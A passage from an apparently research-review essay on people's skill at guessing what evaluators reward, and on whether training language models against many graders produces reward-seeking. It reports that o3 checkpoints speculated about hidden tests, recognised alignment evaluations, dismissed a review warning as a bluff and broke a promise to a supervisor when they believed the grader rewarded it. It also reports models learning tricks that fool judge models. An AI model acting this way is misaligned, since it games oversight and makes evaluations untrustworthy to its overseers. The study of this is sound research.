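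Intelligence explains only some of this. In the studies that Kleinmann and colleagues reviewed, ATIC correlated with intelligence test scores at 0.20 to 0.30. Melchers and colleagues found that intelligence accounted for about 5% of the differences in interview scores, and that ATIC accounted for another 5% to 9%.

These results don't show that people can work out what different evaluators want. A candidate who believes that managers should always be assertive will look perceptive throughout an assessment center run by an employer who agrees. *Establishing the Cross-Situational Convergence of the Ability to Identify Criteria* (Speer, Christiansen and colleagues, 2014) compared exercises that called for different behavior. After each of six exercises, 173 American business students chose the three most important and three least important of 13 dimensions. The researchers scored these choices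 against the judgments of eight experienced assessors, who, for example, ranked delegation last in importance for a meeting with an unhappy client but fifth for a meeting with a subordinate.

The average score was 7.1 out of 12, while random guessing would earn about 3.7. Students' scores on two exercises had an average correlation of 0.22 when the exercises made similar demands and 0.21 when they made very different ones, so the skill carried over about as well to very different demands as to similar ones. The students with the highest scores also changed their minds most when the demands changed.

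However, it did not carry over strongly. The correlations were so low that a student's score on one exercise did little to predict their score on the next. Only the combined score from all six exercises correlated substantially with overall performance, at 0.40. The exercises were also all from one assessment center with one list of dimensions, so the students had to adapt to new tasks but not to a new institution.

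Kleinmann and colleagues describe a 2007 study by König and others that comes closer to a change of evaluator, because candidates went through both an interview and an assessment center. ATIC in the interview correlated at 0.34 with performance in the assessment center, and ATIC in the assessment center correlated at 0.29 with performance in the interview. But Speer and colleagues point out that both procedures measured the same three dimensions.

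### Reading evaluators as part of the job

If this skill only improved interview ratings, employers would want to remove its influence. Ingold and colleagues tested whether it was also useful at work. They recruited 97 employed people who were about to apply for new jobs. The participants paid about $30 for interview training, which included a realistic mock interview with a prize of about $80 for the day's best performer. Their current supervisors rated their work confidentially and did not see the interview results.

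ATIC correlated 0.23 with interview scores and 0.29 with supervisors' ratings. Interview scores correlated 0.24 with those ratings, so skill at guessing what the interviewers wanted predicted job performance at least as well as doing well in the interview. An earlier assessment-center study by Jansen and others, which Kleinmann and colleagues describe, found a similar correlation of 0.27 between ATIC and supervisors' ratings. ATIC also improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

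Ingold and colleagues conclude that interviews predict job performance partly because they reward this skill. When they adjusted for ATIC, the correlation between interview scores and supervisors' ratings fell from 0.24 to 0.19. They emphasize that the remaining correlation was no longer statistically significant, but it was still about four fifths of the original, so the skill explains a small part of why interviews predict performance.

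Even so, the finding complicates the distinction between real competence and skill at satisfying examiners, because some jobs, such as an architect's, require working out what a client wants. Kleinmann and colleagues argue that managers' jobs rarely come with explicit criteria, so managers have to work out what a situation requires, much as they do in an interview. Someone who recognizes that a task calls for cooperation will cooperate instead of competing with colleagues. Ingold and colleagues add that people perform better with specific goals, which are easier to set if they know how others will judge the result.

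This argument holds only to the extent that the evaluator wants the right things. In the earlier restaurant example, a manager better at reading inspectors would learn that item D could stay dirty without affecting the inspection. The same skill would help the manager serve customers whose wishes were hard to guess. Whether the skill counts as competence or gaming depends on how closely the evaluator's criteria match the institution's goal.

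The argument also suggests that employers may lose useful information if they tell candidates what they are measuring. Kleinmann and colleagues report an experiment in which candidates' performance in one assessment center correlated at 0.62 with their performance in a second when they did not know which dimensions the first measured, and at 0.34 when they did. This is weak evidence that secrecy identifies better workers, because the second center also kept its dimensions secret and so rewarded the same guessing.

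They also describe a flight-simulator study that avoids this problem. It compared how directive people were in the simulator with how directive they said they were in the cockpit a year later. The correlation was 0.43 for people who had not known what the exercise measured and practically zero for those who had. People who know that assessors want directive behavior can probably act that way for an hour. As with the Dutch doctors who knew they were taking a test, the exercise then shows what they can do but is weak evidence of what they usually do.

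### Supervisors are evaluators too

A supervisor's rating is a poor measure of whether this skill improves job performance, because an employee who reads people well may know what the boss notices. Ingold and colleagues' questionnaire asked supervisors, among other things, whether the employee met the formal performance requirements and did the expected tasks. An employee could do well on such questions by concentrating on the visible parts of the job, so ATIC could predict the ratings even if it made no difference to the quality of the work.

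Sales figures or error rates would provide a better test, but none of the studies described here used them. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) comes closest, using university grades and the opinions of fellow students. The researchers interviewed 111 German psychology students twice. In one interview, the students wore ordinary clothes, met another student in a department kitchen and were told to answer honestly. The kitchen was meant to prevent a common problem in studies of faking, which is that participants told to be honest are only partly so. In the other interview, they dressed to meet a faculty member, imagined applying for an attractive master's program and could win 50 euros for a top score.

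| Outside measure | Correlation with ATIC | With the honest interview | With the applicant interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, as students reported them | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Academic performance, as fellow students rated it | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Helpful conduct at university, as students rated their own | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

ATIC correlated more strongly with fellow students' opinions than with grades, as one would expect if it helped people make a good impression. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and so could the correlation with grades be. Making a good impression could also raise grades, because graders are evaluators too.

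Students scored higher when they were trying to impress, averaging 3.62 out of 5 instead of 3.20. The last two columns show that trying to impress also made the interview a better guide to academic performance but a much worse guide to helpfulness. Buehl and colleagues suggest that impressing an interviewer takes some of the same abilities as academic work, while honest answers reveal more about personality. The correlation of 0.51 may be too high, because students who were frank in the kitchen were probably also frank in the questionnaire about their conduct. The two interviewers also behaved somewhat differently, but the pattern remained largely the same after the researchers adjusted for this.

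ATIC may have contributed only slightly to this improvement. Its correlation with the gain from the honest interview to the applicant interview was 0.16, which was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test. Intelligence had a similar correlation with the gain, at 0.18.

Another result counts against the idea that ATIC mainly helps people please their bosses. In *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*, Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert (2023) used a test in which people judge possible responses to situations at work. Adding ATIC scores to the test scores improved predictions of how colleagues rated a person's dealings with others, but not of how supervisors rated the person's work. This held among 136 students and 154 employees, and again among another 266 people. If ATIC worked by impressing supervisors, it should have helped predict their ratings.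 But the test measured cooperativeness, which probably matters more to colleagues than to a supervisor judging completed tasks, and colleagues can be impressed too.

### Questions that don't give away the answer

Latham and Itzchakov argue that ATIC raises interview scores only because many interviewers ask poor questions. In the original form of the situational interview, every question contains a dilemma, so no answer is obviously the desirable one. Latham and Itzchakov added dilemmas to ten questions from earlier ATIC research. In one of the original questions, candidates had to say what they would do if a client demanded a lot of preparatory work and then turned down their offer. In the new version, the candidates had also turned away other jobs to make time for this client, and might still win the contract if they cut their price by 30%.

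The researchers randomly gave 148 students in Israel one version or the other. ATIC correlated at 0.51 with interview scores when the questions contained no dilemma and at 0.05 when they did. The students were about equally good at identifying the dimensions in both versions, but with a dilemma they could not use this knowledge to work out what to say.

An earlier experiment with 280 people supports this explanation and gives clearer evidence of causation. Some participants learned in advance that the questions measured teamwork. This raised their average score from 3.20 to 3.36 on questions without dilemmas but made no difference on questions with dilemmas.

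The dilemmas also made the questions harder, which may partly explain the lower correlation. Latham and Itzchakov did not measure job performance in these experiments, so they can't show whether the dilemmas removed an unfair advantage for perceptive candidates or useful information about them. In earlier research by Klehe and Latham, scores on the teamwork questions had a correlation of 0.41 with teamwork in a business program, even though knowing what the questions measure apparently gives candidates no advantage. An interview can therefore predict performance without rewarding people for guessing its purpose.

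Instead of rotating examiners to make it harder to know what the next one wants, institutions can pose a good dilemma, which makes that knowledge less useful. Someone skilled at reading evaluators might still learn which side of a dilemma a particular employer prefers, and reusing the same questions would make this easier.

### Test-wiseness and coaching

Education researchers Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel described a related skill, test-wiseness, much earlier. *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (1965) defined it as the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. Unlike ATIC, test-wiseness is by definition independent of knowledge of the subject, so it can't be part of the competence the test is meant to measure.

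They distinguished techniques that work regardless of who wrote the test, such as managing time and ruling out impossible answers, from those that depend on the author's purpose or habits. For example, a student can answer the easy questions first in any examination, but noticing that the longest answer is usually correct on one teacher's tests is learning about that teacher. This resembles the distinction between preparing for a specific evaluator and having a general skill at reading evaluators, except that these general techniques don't involve reading anybody.

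Coaching usually teaches some of both, along with the subject itself, and its effects are smaller than many people think. Donald Powers and Donald Rock (1999) estimated that commercial coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, raised scores by about 8 points on the verbal section and 18 on the math section, each scored from 200 to 800. Because students had chosen whether to get coaching, the researchers had to adjust for other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

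Practice on its own also helps. John Hausknecht and colleagues (2007) combined 50 studies of people who retook tests of mental ability and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was larger when people also received coaching and when they retook the same test. Some of what they learned was therefore tied to particular questions. The rest could reflect test-wiseness, familiarity with that type of problem or less anxiety. These results don't show that practice on written tests makes people better at satisfying an interviewer or an inspector.

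### Practice and honesty

The closest evidence on whether meeting many evaluators builds this skill comes from 319 applicants in a real medical school selection procedure. Applicants who had prepared more for the interview did better in it, and their higher ATIC statistically accounted for all of this advantage. Preparation may therefore work by teaching candidates what interviewers look for. But the researchers did not assign anyone to prepare, so applicants who were already perceptive may have been more likely to realize that they should.

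Kleinmann et al. and Ingold et al. leave open whether training or experience improves ATIC. An experiment could test this by giving some people repeated practice with one interviewer and others a new interviewer with new criteria each time, then measuring everyone's ATIC in a procedure none of them had met before. Feedback would probably matter a great deal. A rejected applicant often isn't told why, while a restaurant or a bank gets a list of faults after every inspection and so has a better chance to learn how inspectors think.

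It is also unclear whether people who are good at identifying criteria are less honest. Buehl and colleagues gave their students a personality questionnaire with scales for sincerity, fairness, lack of greed and modesty. ATIC correlated negatively with all four, from −0.12 to −0.23. Only the correlation with modesty was statistically significant, and an immodest person isn't necessarily dishonest.

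Applicants' answers to personality questionnaires suggest how the skill might help people misrepresent themselves. Many applicants describe an ideal employee, with high scores on traits that have little to do with one another. Yet the questionnaires still seem to predict job performance, which Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012) tried to explain with ATIC in a study of 149 people. Kleinmann and colleagues report that, in research by Klehe and others, ATIC accounted for the link between these idealized answers and performance in an interview and an assessment center, meaning that applicants who were better at working out what evaluators wanted tended both to give such answers and to perform well.

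Being able to work out what evaluators want is different from being willing to deceive them. Buehl and colleagues cite research by Levashina and others in which more intelligent applicants were less likely to fake their answers to a questionnaire about their past experience, but those who did fake gained more from it than less intelligent applicants did. If ATIC works the same way, people with high ATIC could include fewer cheats than average, but those cheats would be harder to catch.

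## Language models trained against many graders

Research on job candidates hasn't shown whether practice with many evaluators makes people better at working out what an evaluator wants, partly because researchers can't control candidates' earlier experience. Developers of language models choose every grader a model trains against, and they can compare copies of the model saved during training.

A language model first learns to predict text, and in doing so acquires knowledge and a wide range of habits. Reinforcement learning then changes those habits by trial and error. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as writing a program, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person or a second language model, and its score is the reward. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because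 the algorithm relies only on the scores, it strengthens whatever led to a high score, including tricks the grader did not detect.

### A strategy that works with every grader

A habit that one grader rewards, such as writing long answers, may lose marks with another, but working out what the current grader rewards and supplying it earns marks with all of them. If training favors whatever works most widely, a changing set of graders should produce reward-seeking, a tendency to pursue what the model believes its grader rewards, even when the model's designers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

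But solving the user's problem also works with every grader, since each grader of a programming exercise is supposed to reward a program that does what the user asked. Which strategy earns more reward depends partly on whether the model can tell the graders apart. Suppose four graders with different flaws take turns. Honest work passes each grader 80% of the time. An answer that exploits one grader's flaw always passes that grader and always fails with the other three.

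| Strategy | Pass rate if the model can identify the grader | Pass rate if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 80% | 80% |
| Exploiting one grader's flaw | 100% | 25% |

Hiding the grader helps here only because the flaws differ. If all four graders shared a flaw, a model that exploited it would pass every time. Hiding the grader is also difficult, since programming tasks often contain clear cues about what the grader checks.

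Training may not remove reward-seeking even when honest work earns the highest reward. A reward-seeking model that couldn't identify its grader would do honest work because that would give it the best chance of a high score. It would then earn the same reward as a model that did honest work without seeking reward, so training would not favor either one.

Another objection is that reward may shape a model's habits without becoming its goal. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post that models how reward-seeking might emerge, gives the extreme case of a model that memorizes a good action for every training task. This model would score perfectly without representing reward.

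### Which motives training selects

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to compare these possibilities. They treat a model as a collection of computations that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. To predict how a motive will fare, they ask what actions it would lead to and how much those actions would increase the motive's influence over the finished model.

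In their example, a programming model's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a model that estimates how good an answer is. A motive to write correct code does well, but not as well as possible, because some tests are wrong and the reward model can be misled. Three kinds of motive could earn the full reward:

| Motive | What it pursues | Why it earns reward |
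|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward itself, or something very close to it | It adapts to whatever the grader rewards |
| Scheming | Something beyond training, such as long-term power | A high score preserves its influence for later |
| A kludge | Many narrow aims, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reward model in another | The narrow aims together cover all of training |

Variety in training works against a kludge of narrow aims. When a new task fits none of the model's narrow aims, but the model can work out what would score well, the update strengthens motives that apply everywhere. Mallen and Shlegeris add, however, that a developer may use only a handful of kinds of reward, and then one narrow aim for each might be enough. On this account, a million programming tasks scored by the same sort of test may do less to discourage a kludge than a smaller collection with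 many kinds of grader.

A model's starting point also affects what it learns. Many models probably finish training without learning tricks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A model that gets caught using a trick early may never try a subtler version that would have worked. General motives may be simpler for a network to represent, but narrow habits are quicker to use because they require no reasoning about reward. The motive that developers intended may also start with an advantage if they describe it clearly to the model.

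Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that a model might instead develop the general goal of being deployed, even if that meant getting less reward. Developers could catch a pure reward-seeker by truthfully offering it a high reward for bad behavior, but a model that aimed to be deployed would have a reason to decline. Varying the graders favors both goals over a kludge of narrower ones, since both apply in every task. Redwood Research also says it is far from certain that such motives will emerge.

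### A toy model of training diversity

*Physics of RL* turns part of this reasoning into equations. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. For each environment, meaning a task together with its grader,

expected reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

Here p is the chance that an attempt involves reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill is the average reward of such attempts, and the local skill is the average reward of the rest, which rely on habits specific to that environment.

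Conditions favor reward-seeking most clearly when it starts out rare but earns more than the local habits, and carries over to other environments while the local habits hardly do. Reward-seeking then spreads until the local habits improve enough to earn just as much. Adding environments speeds up the spread, because practicing reward-seeking in one helps it in all the others, but doesn't help the local habits catch up.

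A simplified version shows how much this can matter. Let reward-seeking earn 0.5 more than the local habits for 20 units of training, after which the gap closes. Until then, the log-odds of reward-seeking, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), grow at this rate:

growth per unit of training = number of environments × 0.5 × p × (1 − p)

The factor p is there because training can strengthen only what the model actually does, so a rare tendency grows slowly at first.

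| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 89% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 10% |
| 120 | Over 99% | 99% |

A tendency's frequency changes very little until the number of environments reaches a threshold, and then the tendency suddenly takes over. A tendency that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to take over. The fuller simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of trade-off, with initial frequency and the number of environments needed forming a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales.

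The result depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking earns more at the start. If it earned less, adding environments in the simplified version would make it disappear faster. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts, an assumption it calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that reasoning about reward has a downside, so training might not favor it where it adds little to ordinary skill. The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over widely and isn't reward-seeking. The model includes only habits tied to one environment, which is a serious gap because general competence at doing what users ask is the main rival to reward-seeking.

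Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* puts more weight on the strategies a model happens to try early, since a strategy that succeeds early becomes more common and so gets more chances to succeed. If that is right, a model that begins with honest habits might keep them under many graders. *Physics of RL* doesn't really contradict this, since how common a strategy is at the start matters a great deal there too. It also doesn't predict what happens if only the graders change, because each new environment brings a new task.

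### Growing attention to graders in o3

The best evidence from a real training run comes from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examined copies of o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. It looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In one case, the model's written reasoning included speculation about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its code.

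Metagaming became more common both in tests of engineering skill and in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model lies, cheats or evades control. The model mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of them at first and 20.6% later, although this stretch of training included no such evaluations. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

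Later training, including alignment training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming at the end of capability training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An incentive to underperform on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the second test, the model's misbehavior rate also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act honestly for the right reasons or still took oversight into account without writing it down.

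Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also grew during training runs more recent than o3's. The released o3 sometimes output text saying that a task looked like a test of alignment, and treating the task as a test affected how often it misbehaved. Good behavior in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, much as clean laboratory results were weaker evidence of low road emissions from Volkswagen's cars.

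*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested how o3 behaved when reward and instructions conflicted. The model had to output an odd or an even number, and a field labeled as reward hinted at the opposite of what the instructions asked for. A copy saved late in capability training followed the hint more often than an early copy or the released o3 did. It ignored the hint when the label was something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss". A warning that a person would review its reasoning did not entirely stop it from following the hint, and it sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff in its reasoning.

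Readers disagreed about what this meant. One argued that only a model close to a reward-seeker would fall for such an obvious trap, since a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that the model's written reasoning was too convoluted to show whether it sought reward for its own sake or for some further purpose.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model that is shown a hint may recognize it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders before testing them, by training the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that all treated some false claim as true.

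Their main experiments used matters of programming style with no right answer. One was whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. Teaching a model only that its grader likes comprehensions would be inconclusive, because it might infer that users like them as well. So the researchers made two copies of each model and taught them opposite facts. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

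gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that always sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented European law.

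To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader over users. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because its measured preference had still shifted toward users compared with the original model's.

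They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards and that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gap in favor of the grader averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it averaged 15 points, compared with 2. Both results come from comprehensions in short Python tasks. The invented documents did not mention test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

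However, both models had trained only on programming tasks with automatic tests, so the large gap in the first model shows that strong reward-seeking doesn't require a wide variety of graders. It is unknown whether variety would have strengthened it.

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the o3 copies similarly sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the invented law as training went on, while their choices among those three changed little. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, using documents that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task.

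| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and much less honest when it expected the opposite. An ordinary evaluation that rewarded honesty could therefore have made the late copy look like an improvement.

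These copies had no safety training, and all came from a single training run. Most of the tasks were short. A model might respond more to one set of documents because that set was more persuasive, although this wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew. Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the range of training tasks may not be enough to remove reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an honest model on all of them. Their results don't show that a wider range makes reward-seeking worse, because the later copies had more training of every kind.

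### Combining several graders

Early attempts to use more than one grader aimed to prevent overoptimization, in which a reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models was almost always better than using one. In reinforcement learning, though, overoptimization disappeared only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the language model's original behavior. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported about the same benefit with less computation, using one reward model with three separate outputs.

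Later work tried to make the grader itself harder to fool. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on examples designed to deceive them. Language models that learned from these reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under standard training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found such reward models harder to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a large model checked recent answers every five training steps for new tricks to penalize. Over a training run on counseling conversations, it added 20 penalties and retired some of them.

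Unlike a rotation of graders, a fixed committee that always combines its scores in the same way is in effect one grader with its own flaws. This may be why averaging four evaluators' scores did not stop accuracy from falling in the mathematics experiment described at the beginning.

### Tricks that fool one judge or many

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared seven judges, which are language models that grade answers. They gave small models the same mathematics problems under each judge, with one judge per run. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, and the researchers wanted to predict which kind a model would learn to give. Their prediction was the product of two numbers, which they called exposure:

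exposure = how often the model already gives such answers × how often the judge accepts them

In all 12 of the main runs in which a model learned a trick, it first learned the one with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest judge acceptance rate was learned first in only 6 of those runs. In one further experiment, a trick that the judge accepted 61% of the time beat one that it accepted 90% of the time, because the model already produced the less accepted trick several times as often.

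The models therefore didn't need to work out what their judge would reward. They happened on tricks that earned reward and repeated them, which supports the view that reward can shape habits without becoming a goal. But these models were far smaller than o3, and the researchers had taught them the tricks beforehand because the tricks would otherwise have been too rare. The models also learned tricks only on hard problems, where an honest answer seldom earned any reward.

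How often judges accept a trick gives a rough idea of whether a model would learn it under rotation. For example, a model might try two tricks equally often. One of four judges always accepts the first trick and the other three never do, while each of the four accepts the second 60% of the time. If the model trains only against the judge that always accepts the first trick, it should learn that trick. If the four judges take turns, the first trick's acceptance rate drops to 25% and the second's stays at 60%, so the model should learn the second. Rotation would then have replaced a trick that fools one judge with one that exploits a blind spot shared by all four. Nobody has tested this prediction.

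*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also used one judge per run and found little sign of real learning. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of a model's answers to new mathematics problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the larger of two models for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, so one better judge may be more useful than several poor ones.

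Models trained under one judge sometimes also score well under another. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), models trained under one judge to write long research reports also did better than the alternatives under a judge that wasn't used in training. So the models hadn't learned only what suited the original judge. But the result doesn't show that the reports were better, because a trick that works on one judge can work on others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learned a formula for persuading its judge without doing what the user had asked. The formula also worked on two stronger judges, and in creative writing the model beat Google's much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

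The model used the same approach on all the judges, so this wasn't a skill at reading them either. An unfamiliar judge is a good check on gaming only if its mistakes differ from those of the judge used in training.

### An experiment that changes only the graders

No published experiment seems to have rotated graders while keeping the tasks the same and then measured reward-seeking. Lyu and colleagues, and Wang, changed the judge only between runs. Yang and colleagues' random subsets of criteria and the evolving penalties did change the grading during a run, but those studies measured whether the answers improved, not whether the model had started to pursue whatever its grader rewarded.

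An experiment could start from identical copies of a model and give them the same tasks and the same amount of training. The first group would have a single grader throughout each run, but the grader would vary between runs so that no one grader's flaws decided the result. The second would have all the graders in turn, with clues to which one was scoring. The third would have the same rotation without clues, and the fourth would always receive the average of all the graders' scores. The graders should be equally strict, and each should have a known flaw of its own and one they all share.

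After training, the researchers would measure three things. The first is the true quality of the answers, checked in a way that never affects the reward. The second is whether the model, without further training, exploits a new flaw in a new grader when the task materials describe that flaw. The third is the gap between copies of the model taught opposite facts about the grader, which Højmark and colleagues also measured.

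| What training produced | True quality | Response to the new grader's flaw | Gap in favor of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Ignores it | Little change |
| Tricks for particular graders | Little change | Repeats old tricks, which fail | Little change |
| Reward-seeking | May rise or fall | Exploits it | Grows |

If the invariance argument is right, the gap should grow most in the group that can identify its changing graders. If rotation mainly makes tricks not worth using, true quality should be highest in the group that can't identify them. The experiment should also include versions with few tasks and with many, since *Physics of RL* treats a new task and a new grader as a single change.

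Each group would need many runs, because chance affects which trick a model finds first. A small model may be unable to work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards, so finding no reward-seeking in it would be weak evidence about larger models. A large model may already have a strong tendency to seek reward before the experiment begins, as gpt-oss-120b did with its gap of 33 points, so the researchers would have to measure the gap before training as well as after.

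## Where the comparison between people and trained models fails

Until someone runs such an experiment, evidence about people has to substitute for much of the missing evidence about models. Ajeya Cotra made one of the clearest comparisons between the two in a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes. In her scenario, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make a parent's decisions, such as choosing a school. The child has no résumés or references and must rely on interviews and work trials they invent.

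Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who have their own plans and want control of the money. The child could ask for a five-year plan, but can't judge which plan is good. If the child chose the adult whose decisions were most like the child's own, the company would be run as an eight-year-old would run it. All three types also have a reason to behave well during a trial period.

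The child stands for a developer, and hiring stands for training, which searches through many possible models for one that scores well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* later reuses the story and focuses mainly on the schemers. Sycophants matter just as much to whether rotation works, because both types get hired by working out what the evaluator wants. A different eight-year-old each day would give both types more practice at this and catch few of their mistakes.

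Cotra admits that the analogy is imperfect. Its main weakness for judging rotation is that training changes the model it tests, while hiring does not change the applicants.

### Incentives and motives

Rules for people mostly work by changing which behavior is rewarded. When American air monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored, and when prizes for Kenyan teachers ended, their pupils' advantage disappeared. This is what we would expect if the rules had changed people's incentives but not their motives.

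The best-known evidence that outside control can do more than this comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels (under $3) for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Averaging the study's weekly counts gives these figures:

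| Period | Late pickups per week, centers with the fine | Late pickups per week, other centers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Next eight weeks | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Four weeks after the fine ended | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that they were imposing on a generous teacher until the fine made the extra time seem like a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way after the fine ended. Or their motives may never have changed. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. They would then have learned from the fine that the manager was not that strict, and still known this after it ended. The data fit both explanations, so the most famous example of control changing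 people's motives may only show that it changed their beliefs.

The fine was also small. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught went up.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether rewards "crowd out" intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the existing experiments and concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed and cited their own, which found that tangible rewards do reduce it. Cameron and Pierce insisted, in a reply to critics including Ryan and Deci, that they had included every relevant study. They later published *Pervasive negative effects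 of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* with Katherine Banko.

*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) shows why both sides could find support. In laboratory experiments, people who had received rewards later chose to do the activity less often, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, but rewards had no clear overall effect on how interesting people said they found it. In workplaces, rewards and intrinsic motivation had no overall association. Positive feedback was associated with higher motivation in both settings, so an evaluator who tells people what they did well may strengthen the motives that a penalty alone could weaken.

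The laboratory results are weak evidence about auditors or hospitals. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, nearly all of these experiments measured how long people persisted at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing.

### When the monitoring stops

Hospital hand-washing is closer to the inspections described earlier. *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study that electronically monitored more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years. According to UCLA Anderson Review, hand-washing increased for 20 months, but by the third year it had fallen back to its level in the first month of the program.

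After nine hospital units stopped monitoring hand hygiene, compliance there fell below its level before monitoring began. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests in Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so neither remained once the penalties ended. Dai adds that the researchers had no data on the psychology. Nine units is also a small number, and a hospital that stops monitoring may have lost interest in hand-washing for other reasons.

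Human observers seem to have an even briefer effect. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared electronic monitoring with human auditors and found that an auditor's presence changed behavior only briefly.

In these cases oversight rarely left behind people who did the right thing unprompted, and it may sometimes have made them less willing to.

### What training leaves behind

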